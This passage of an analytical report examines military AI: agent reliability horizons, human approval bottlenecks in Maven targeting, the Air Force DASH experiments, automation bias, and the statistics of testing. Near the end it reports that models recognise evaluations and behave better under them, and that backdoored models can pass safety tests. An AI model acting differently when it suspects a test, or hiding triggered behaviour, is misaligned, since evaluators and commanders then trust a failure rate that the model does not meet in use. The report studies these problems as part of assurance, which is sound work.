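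Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a later analysis which found that agents' failure rates fall as a task proceeds. That analysis uses a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k to the formula:

T_q = T_50 × (ln q / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

Setting k = 1 gives the constant failure rate again, while a smaller k means that more failures come early. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, which is closer to what METR measured, and a 99% horizon of 50 seconds. METR's type of curve, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%, gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. The data are not enough to determine which curve is right, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

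Even the finding that failure rates fall may be an artifact of mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers, with a half-life of 1 hour on one kind and 16 hours on the other. Its failure rate on each kind never changes. But it fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks still running are increasingly the easy ones. Of the tasks still running at the start of each hour, the agent fails 27% in the first hour, 20% in the second, 14% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone cannot distinguish this effect from a real decline. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all four models in the table, METR's type of curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, holds steady or rises within each task.

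Repeated runs of the same task carry more information. Using them, Zhao finds no evidence in METR's data that any model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the five most capable models in the older of METR's two data releases, Zhao finds signs that the rate rises. If it does, an agent would need the most supervision in the last hours of a task, even after a good start. But the result depends on several assumptions that Zhao cannot verify from the data, and in the newer release it disappears if Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed with human testers.

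The constant-rate model is still useful for showing how much supervision helps. An agent with a 16-hour half-life completes a 16-hour task 50% of the time. If the task is divided into eight two-hour stages, the agent has a 92% chance of completing each one. If a supervisor checks every stage, catches every failure and allows one fresh attempt, the chance of completing the whole task rises to 95%. A role that rules out those checks therefore needs a far better agent to be as reliable. This calculation optimistically assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, where retrying would not help, and varied only on the rest.

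If the 131-day doubling time continued and applied equally at 99%, as METR expects of the trend, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon did under a constant failure rate, or about 3.7 years after it with k = 0.6. That would be in mid-2028 or around the end of 2029. These dates are too uncertain to use in procurement planning, but they suggest that models would take years to go from succeeding at 16-hour tasks half the time to succeeding 99% of the time.

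### Why software tasks are not military ones

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the result. Ord points out that they also involve no interaction with other agents and only lax limits on resources. A brigade headquarters, by contrast, has ambiguous orders, limited fuel, and an enemy trying to make its plan fail. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential growth but quite different horizons. No one has published a horizon for military staff work, and a 16-hour horizon for debugging is weak evidence of what it would be.

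METR has begun testing models on much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds them weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the full title of its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Deciding which enemy movements matter is closer to that kind of work than to fixing a program.

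Ramez Naam makes a stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November 2026. He argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI show models handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. He says the 80%-success horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Staff may give agents different work as the agents improve, which would distort the trend, but the data do cover tasks that people needed done.

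The nearest public measure of an extended military-style operation comes from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

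This agrees reasonably well with METR's figure. An agent with a 16-hour half-life should complete a 20-hour task 42% of the time, and ten attempts are too few to distinguish 42% from 30%. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a real military network, the penalty could be severe. A criminal who breaks into three companies out of ten can still profit, but an intelligence service that fails seven times may have revealed seven routes into networks it had spent years studying. The highest failure rate at which its attacks are still worthwhile is therefore much lower.

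### Where this limit still holds

The inability to work without supervision no longer limits military use of AI for a drone's final approach. Armed forces use terminal guidance in combat because they would otherwise lose most of their drones, and the drone flies unsupervised for half a minute, only after a person has chosen the target.

By the strict definition, the technology may not be the binding constraint on drones choosing targets without a human either. CSIS says that full autonomy is absent from Ukraine mainly because AI has not developed far enough. But Ukrainian forces also want humans to make the decision to engage, so a better algorithm would not by itself put a drone with no pilot into that role. CSIS adds that autonomy on land, at sea and under water is less advanced than in the air because the obstacles are more complex.

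Whether software can work unsupervised depends largely on whether someone can check the finished work. Suppose an agent has an even chance of completing a planning task that would take a person 12 hours, and an officer needs an hour to tell a good plan from a bad one. If each attempt is independent, the officer spends an average of two hours checking for each usable plan, instead of 12 hours writing one. Nobody has to watch the agent while it works, as long as it can't act on the plan. Tasks of this kind have quickly become feasible as horizons have grown, because a 50% success rate is enough for them.

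If the agent issues orders as it goes, the trucks will have left before the officer arrives in the morning. The relevant measure is then something like the 99% horizon, which may be 14 minutes or less than one minute. An agent that works alone all night also has more opportunity to do things nobody told it to do. For long tasks with irreversible steps, the old limit therefore still holds in late 2026, and would even if nobody had reason to doubt the model's aims.

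## Speed, and the time that human approval takes

An accurate AI system that can work alone is still of little use if its answers come too late. Claims that AI makes armed forces faster often conflate three quantities. Response time is how long a model takes to answer on the hardware available. Staff time is the human work that the answer replaces. Approval time is how long people then take to check the answer and decide whether to act on it. A planning tool might respond in eight seconds and replace an hour of staff work, but the plan might then wait forty minutes for a colonel to read it.

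### Large models on small drones

Response time now seldom matters much in a headquarters with a good connection to a data centre. On a small drone, it still rules out large reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Steckler considers these models too slow for battle but gives no timings. Rough arithmetic shows why he is probably right.

For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory, so

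tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model in memory

Suppose a drone's computer can read 200 gigabytes a second from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and can produce at most 57 tokens a second. If it reasons for 2,000 tokens before deciding, the drone waits at least 35 seconds. At 120 km/h it covers about 1.2 km in that time, so a drone whose model started reasoning one kilometre from the target would reach it before the model finished. A model ten times larger would take almost six minutes.

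Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but the whole model still has to fit in the drone's memory. The drone could send queries to a data centre, but only over the link that jammers cut. A small image detector avoids the problem because it processes each frame in a single pass and generates no text. Larger aircraft can carry bigger computers, so the drone's size and price are the main reasons it can't use a reasoning model.

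### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. If f is the share of the original time that goes on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose that finding a target, identifying it and choosing a weapon take 90 minutes, and human approval takes another ten. AI that does those first steps fifty times faster cuts them to 1.8 minutes. The whole process then takes 11.8 minutes instead of 100, which is about 8.5 times faster, and approval accounts for 85% of that time. Even instant analysis could not make the process more than ten times faster.

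On these numbers, the pressure next falls on the time that human approval takes. Making the AI another ten times faster would save about 1.6 minutes, while cutting approval from ten minutes to five would save five minutes and require no new technology.

Amdahl's law describes how long one target takes from start to finish. A headquarters that works on many targets at once can handle more per day by adding reviewers, even if each target takes as long as before. Most public claims about military AI concern the number of targets handled per day.

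### Maven and the targeting tempo in Iran

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for AI-assisted targeting, and the data company Palantir is its main contractor. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to find objects in drone video. The system combines satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map, marks possible targets, and ranks the weapons that could strike them. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports over 100,000 users, up from a reported 20,000 in May 2025.

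Much of the time Maven saves would otherwise be spent on clerical work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the project, as saying that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If gathering took no time, the work could go up to 33 times faster without anyone analysing the data less carefully. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. That comparison covers staff time and doesn't include either cell's error rate.

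The best-known figures are for targets processed per day. According to Steckler, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that US forces could once process fewer than 100, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) gives the last two numbers and attributes them to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. CSIS traces the tenfold and fivefold gains to an anonymous official at the same agency in Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. All three accounts therefore appear to rest on one unnamed person, whose agency produced Maven's computer-vision models. None of them explains what the official counted as a processed target, or how many were wrong at each speed.

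Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that computer vision found the targets, while language models sped up the steps around a decision. The last jump, from 1,000 to 5,000, therefore doesn't mean that Claude was finding targets.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That pace appears to match the official's middle figure, though some of the targeting work was done before the strikes began. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied coordinates while planners were preparing the attack. The pace then fell. Steckler counts more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate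 of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

That is at most a tenth of 5,000, so the machine's speed probably did not limit the tempo. Human approval may have limited it, but the supply of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting could as easily have done so.

A hypothetical example shows when approval would become the limit. Suppose a command has fifty reviewers who each work a twelve-hour shift every day, which gives them a total of 36,000 minutes a day. Suppose also that 10% of the targets the software proposes are wrong, and that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time.

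| Targets a day | Minutes for each | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 360 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 90% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 7.2 | 50% | 250 |

When the number of targets rises from 1,000 to 5,000, the number of wrong ones that get through rises 25-fold, even though the software is no less accurate. If the command insists on half an hour for each target, its fifty reviewers can approve 1,200 a day, however many the software proposes. It would need 209 reviewers to approve 5,000 a day. At the pace CSIS estimated for Iran, fifty reviewers would have between 72 and 120 minutes for each target, which is enough for a serious check of many targets, though probably not of a moving one.

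The military has not made public how long it takes over each decision or how many sources it uses to corroborate a target. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that judging the quality of vetting would require both figures. GZERO Media reports her view that the ability to cross-check is eroding. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, but it cites no error rates, so its claim is hard to assess.

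It is also unclear how much the extra speed helped. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in November, nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told him that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If the 400th target of the day contributes little to winning, the gain G from processing it faster is small, and hurrying is justified only if the error rate is also small.

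### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published figures that, unlike Maven's, include an error rate as well as speed. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers from industry and the Air Force watched crews manage simulated battles, wrote software to help them, and compared the results with and without the software.

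The first experiment, in April, was the most modest. Officials said the tools let crews deal with twice as many problems and produce three times as many valid solutions. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force also claimed planning became seven times faster with no more mistakes than before.

DASH 2 dealt with a narrower task, choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Seven teams had two weeks to build their tools. Henley writes in an official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that accuracy was "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude was more cautious. He told reporters that people had written three plans in about 16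 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds, but that not all of the software's plans were workable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. Breaking Defense calculates from his figures that the software was 400 times faster.

Someone still has to check the plans for those mistakes. If checking takes two minutes per plan, a checked plan takes 7.3 minutes when people write it and about two when software does, so the software's 400-fold advantage shrinks to less than fourfold. Checking all 6,000 solutions at that rate would take one person 200 hours. A commander needs only one good plan for each problem and could stop at the first that passes, but one who wants the best of 300 plans has to rely on software to rank them.

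In DASH 3, plans were longer and had to account for fuel, routes, timing and risk. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of those from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the standard. This is the strongest public evidence here that machine planning can be both faster and more accurate. Since about half of the human plans failed, it would be a mistake to treat human approval as the most reliable test of a plan.

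However, the result compares the best machines with typical people. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one algorithm beat the humans on both speed and errors, which is a narrower claim than AI beating them in general. The simulation also did not fully include weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays themselves. Weather caused the one specific kind of mistake that the general had described in DASH 2, so the new test may have given the software fewer chances to repeat it. The Air Force again reported faster decisions after MASH, a 2026 follow-up (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

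### Why some defences already fire automatically

Decades ago, armed forces stopped requiring a person to approve each use of some weapons, because there was no time for it. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 27 km away. If the missile travels at 900 metres a second and the crew wants to hit it 9 km from the ship, it reaches that point in 20 seconds. If confirming the track and launching an interceptor takes six seconds, and the interceptor needs ten more to get there, the crew has four seconds to decide. Against a missile a third as fast they would have 44 seconds, but several missiles arriving together would use up that time too.

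For this reason, the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system has an automatic mode, and its Phalanx gun, a last defence against missiles, can search, track and fire on its own once the crew switches it on. Officers decide earlier, when they choose the mode and set limits on what the weapon may engage. Automatic fire is easier to accept at sea than in a city. A fast object flying straight at a warship usually has nobody on board, and failing to fire may mean losing the ship and its crew, so G is very large. If a machine can respond adequately and a person can't, requiring a person's approval amounts to giving up the defence.

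The exception is an aircraft with people in it. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) notes that investigators found Aegis had worked as designed and its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain approved the launch himself, and having a person in the loop made the outcome worse.

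### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly checking whether it is wrong. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the same events among students with no aid. Both groups had working gauges, but the students with an aid watched them less closely.

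The opposite error is trusting a machine too little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a common progression from too much trust to too little. When a technology is new and fashionable, people expect more than it can deliver and overlook its mistakes. Later it may improve faster than its reputation, which leaves a "trust gap". The aim is calibration, where people's confidence matches how well the system performs.

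Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested for both distrust of AI and over-reliance on it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. If training has the same effect, a short introductory course could make a sceptical officer too trusting. But the study compared people with different levels of experience and did not train anyone, and its participants were members of the public with no lives at stake.

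Surveys of US officers by Paul Lushenko, an Army officer, suggest that officers do not automatically trust AI and that they care whether a human oversees the system. Such surveys measure what officers say about hypothetical systems, so they can't show how many errors the same officers would catch when tired.

Evidence from officers using real tools is mostly anecdotal. A lieutenant who took part in DASH 3 told Henley that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the software after seeing that some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions". Her trust is well calibrated if she keeps looking for the missing 20%. In Somalia, where the US military first tried Maven's algorithms, analysts quickly stopped using them because the boxes around objects flickered on and off and marked everything. Manson told Hendrix that opinion began to change when an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom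 no analyst had seen. The analysts were right to be wary at first, but one striking success is a weak reason to change their minds, because it doesn't show how often the same algorithm detects people who aren't there.

Speed makes calibration harder. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that time pressure makes people more likely to use quick, intuitive judgement. If a reviewer has seven minutes and the last fifty targets all looked fine, they have good reason to expect that the next will be fine too.

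### Whether hurried approval still counts as control

Requiring a reviewer's approval gives humans control only if the reviewer might realistically refuse. To do that, the reviewer needs time, but also evidence from outside the system and superiors who will accept a slower pace. If the software has already selected the images, written the summary and ranked the target, a reviewer who reads only what is on the screen is mostly checking whether the software's outputs are consistent with each other.

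Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that people had been present at six points in the decision cycle for a strike. She told Hendrix that Maven was replacing them at three of those points and leaving them only a supervisory role at a fourth. A human still made the final decision to hit a target. But errors made at the automated points reach the commander at the end of the cycle, who has fewer colleagues who have looked at the evidence themselves.

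A low refusal rate doesn't show whether approval works, because it could mean that the software is very good or that the reviewers have given up checking. Airports test their screeners by occasionally inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images and recording how many the screeners notice. A targeting cell could similarly add false targets, which a separate team would remove before anyone could strike them. The cell could then measure c, the share of errors that its reviewers catch, when they spend 36 minutes on each target and when they spend seven. If c were close to zero, as it would be with the 20-second checks that +972's sources described for Lavender, the reviewers' signatures would provide very little control.

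To use reviewers' time where it helps most, Kreps suggests that the military could act immediately on identifications in which the system has high confidence, send those with medium confidence to a human, and collect more intelligence on the rest. In a simplified version for the invented command, the software marks 4,000 of its 5,000 daily targets as high-confidence, and nobody reviews them. Reviewers spend 36 minutes on each of the other 1,000 and again catch 90% of the errors. If only 40 of the 500 wrong targets are in the high-confidence group, those 40 get through along with 46 from the reviewed group. The total is 86, compared with 250 when reviewers rushed through all 5,000.

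If the software's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, however, 400 of the errors are in the unreviewed group and 410 get through in total. So the proposal could cut the number of wrong strikes by two-thirds or raise it by two-thirds, depending on whether the software is less confident when it is wrong. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on general tasks got no better at reporting lower confidence when they were wrong over two years of releases. A targeting system might do better, but its operators would need to establish that under wartime conditions before they stopped checking. They also couldn't infer from high confidence whether there was a civilian inside the marked building, unless the system had assessed that as well.

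The effects of faster targeting on civilians remain disputed. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and says that harm increased after AI was introduced. The increase may have other causes, such as a change in the targets or in the rules for striking them, but the finding is evidence against assuming that AI targeting is automatically more precise.

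The deadliest incident that people have connected with AI in the Iran war is the strike on a girls' school in Minab. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reported in March that children died in the strike, and Teleamazonas' *'Proyecto Maven'* (2026) reported in April that a strike that hit a school was under investigation. Neither reports a finding on the cause or attributes the strike to an error by Maven or Claude. An outdated map, a human misjudgement, a weapon that missed and a faulty AI recommendation would each have different implications for human approval, so the strike can't support a conclusion about approval until its cause is established.

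## Proving before use that a system will behave

Hurried reviewers miss some of a system's mistakes, so before commanders use the system, they also need evidence of how often it makes them. They can lack that evidence even when the system is good. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi militants from Yemen, the captain of a warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler, who attributes the story to a defence official, blames missing doctrine and training. The update may well have been good enough, but the captain lacked assurance, meaning evidence from before and during use that a system will behave as required.

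Engineers can check conventional software partly by reading its code and tracing the rules it follows. A neural network's behaviour, as CNAS points out, comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers, which nobody can read in this way. Assurance for frontier models therefore depends heavily on running them many times and counting the failures.

### The rule of three

As with an agent's steps, a system that fails with probability p on each use has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure. If testers see no failures, they can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run unlikely. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for p gives

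p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above that limit would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time.

To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total, and if they see two, about 63,000. The next table applies this calculation to the invented break-even rates from earlier sections.

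| Failure | Highest tolerable rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable drone misses its target | About 95% | 1 |
| Software recommends a wrong target | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Drone hits a bus by mistake | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| Planning tool misdirects a convoy | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Missile-warning system misjudges an attack | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A drone that misses 95% of the time would hit on its first attempt only 5% of the time, so a single hit is enough to show with 95% confidence that a drone misses less often than that. (The 3/n shortcut works only for small failure rates, so the drone row uses the exact formula.) At one trial a minute, day and night, the missile-warning tests would take 57 years.

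A good system can also fail the test. Suppose the planning tool fails once in 20,000 uses, which is half the rate its role allows. It has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail about once in 285,000 uses, a rate 28 times lower than the role requires. Testers could instead give the tool a 90% chance of passing at its actual failure rate, without making it easier for a bad system to pass, by running about 255,000 trials and allowing up to 17 failures.

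### Why a clean record may not carry over to war

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the conditions match those of use, and the system stays the same.

Computers can run 30,000 simulated missions so quickly that testers can easily forget to check whether the results are independent. Suppose the missions consist of 1,000 variations on each of 30 scenarios. If the system either always copes with a scenario or never does, the testers have in effect run 30 trials, and the rule gives a limit of about 10%. When results within a scenario are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per scenario and ρ is the correlation. With m = 1,000 and a ρ of only 0.1, the 30,000 trials count as only about 300 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Writing new scenarios therefore helps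 much more than rerunning old ones, but it takes much more expert time.

Test conditions also differ from those of war. US law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, but testers have to guess what those will be. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade attack drones relatively quickly under its Replicator programme. Steckler reports that they underperformed in Ukraine because limited initial testing had left them unprepared for jamming. Even a small gap in test coverage can hide a much higher failure rate. Suppose tests cover the conditions found in 95% of missions and show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in those conditions. If the system fails on 1% of the remaining missions, its overall failure rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000. More trials in the conditions already covered would not reveal this.

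An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. If a detector fails on one picture in 10,000 because of an unusual paint pattern, it will look excellent in a random sample. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle and push the failure rate toward 100%. Red teams, who search for failures as an enemy would, can find such weaknesses, but a red team that finds nothing has not measured the failure rate. An enemy might also plant a weakness. In an experiment that CNAS describes, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and the models passed standard safety evaluations.

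New versions of frontier models arrive every few months, and strictly speaking, each one sets the trial count, n, back to zero. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release. Completing 30,000 trials in 30 days would require 1,000 a day. If an expert needed 20 minutes to judge each result, judging them all would take 10,000 hours, or about a month's work for 60 people.

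Evidence about the old version still has some value, because successive models often share much of their design and training. But a new release can be worse in some respects, as Rabanser and colleagues found, so that evidence is not enough. An armed force could instead keep using the version it has tested, but the faster models improve, the more capability it gives up.

### Models that recognise a test

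A simple image detector responds to a given picture the same way on a test range and on a battlefield. A frontier model may not, because it has learned from text about AI and how people test it, and artificial scenarios often contain clues that they are tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and it undermines the test if the model behaves differently as a result.

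CNAS reports that on some evaluations for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. That suggests the awareness was causing some of the good behaviour, although inhibiting parts of a network may have other effects too. Both models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how aware today's models are, but they show how quickly awareness can rise from one model to the next. CNAS thinks that scaling up reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, contributes to the rise.

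Suppose a model never oversteps its authority on tasks it classifies as likely tests, but does so on 1 in 1,000 other tasks. If it classifies 80% of tests correctly, testers will measure a rate of 1 in 5,000. If a later version classifies 99% correctly, they will measure 1 in 100,000, so it will look 20 times safer although it is equally dangerous. They may then approve it for a role that can tolerate a rate of 1 in 10,000. In use, where it classifies no tasks as tests, it will overstep at ten times that rate.

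More trials don't solve this, because they measure the wrong rate more precisely. If testers knew in which runs the model didn't suspect a test, they could discard the others. With suspicion in 80% of runs, 30,000 trials without a failure would leave 6,000 useful ones and an upper limit of 1 in 2,000 on the failure rate. But testers can only count the runs in which the model's output shows suspicion, and the model may recognise a test without giving any sign. CNAS warns that training a model to suppress misaligned reasoning can hide the problem without fixing it. Training a model to stop mentioning tests could have a similar effect.

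More realistic tests should help. A headquarters could run a model in what is often called shadow mode, giving it live operational data and comparing its answers with the staff's without acting on the model's output. This works well for a model that writes intelligence summaries, because the inputs are the same as they would be in use. It works less well for an agent, because if the agent orders fuel and none arrives, that is a clue that the task isn't real.

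### What a readiness level leaves out

The Pentagon has long measured the maturity of new technology with technology readiness levels, which run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has been shown to work in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025) note in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A single successful demonstration shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 95%.

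Browne and Bailey propose that an AI system should also have to meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria:

- alignment with its commanders' goals and rules of engagement
- justified confidence, meaning test evidence that it is reliable enough for the particular mission, including under stress
- governance, which includes monitoring for changes in performance after retraining and having a way to shut the system down
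- data readiness, meaning training and test data that represent the mission
- human readiness, meaning operators who understand what the system can and can't do

A system has to pass on all five, so excellent test results would not make up for untrained operators. The standards are hard to set. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass on alignment if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. Such testing is another failure-free run, subject to the same 3/n limit, and a misaligned model that recognises tests could still pass. They acknowledge that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible. They designed the framework for AI that performs specific tasks under human supervision, so it would need further work to cover agents that operate alone.

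### The Pentagon's capacity to test

Military testing was slow even for machines that changed much less often than a frontier model. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019, according to Steckler. He also cites RAND estimates that testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons.

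In May 2025 the Pentagon made deep cuts to the office that oversees operational testing. Steckler puts them at nearly 74% of its staff and 80% of its budget, while Kane and Chaudhry say Hegseth cut the staff roughly in half. The difference may depend on whether contractors count as staff. Kane and Chaudhry also say the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models.

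Much of the work of assuring AI has instead fallen to the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined this work in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of October 14, 2026. According to the report, the Pentagon intends Responsible AI to speed up the adoption of AI systems by making them safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by then, according to Military Times's account of GAO's findings. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April. The working council on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

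The ratio of three people to 378 uses, or one for every 126, overstates the shortage, because the central office mainly writes guidance and policy that the military services and defence agencies are responsible for carrying out. But officials from four of those organisations told GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had run into during the council's hiatus.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, whose purposes included identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the results:

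- six said their teams had identified risks in operational use
- four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's Responsible AI principles
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment

The six are not necessarily a bad sign, since good testing finds risks. The three are more worrying, because monitoring is how operators would discover that a system had changed or that an enemy had found a weakness. Still, some of the projects were at an early stage, and we can't infer much about the other 368 from ten projects.

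GAO recommended that the office define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets, and address its own staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring.

The 2026 defence authorisation act provided for a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for AI oversight. In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry wrote that all three were past their deadlines and none existed. They described a similar weakness in the memorandum NSPM-11, which makes assurance one of its four pillars and orders standardised testing methods, but doesn't say which office should provide assurance and doesn't direct any money to the work.

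The Pentagon's general policies for testing weapons are also poorly suited to software that keeps changing. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for revising them, such as involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development. According to MeriTalk, GAO found that the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

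A lack of assurance keeps a system out of a role only if someone with the authority to refuse it insists on seeing the evidence. The warship captain wouldn't install an update without more certainty, but US forces used Maven extensively in Iran with little public evidence of its accuracy. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified 60% of objects as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry say that these are the latest public test results, and that the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks and has no independent way to find out whether the gap has narrowed. They are arguing for more funding for independent testing, though, and the Pentagon may have classified results.

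### When the field can serve as the test

Before 2022, Ukraine took an average of one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. Steckler reports that the process can now take as little as two weeks. A soldier told him that if a drone fails at the front, they simply stop using it.

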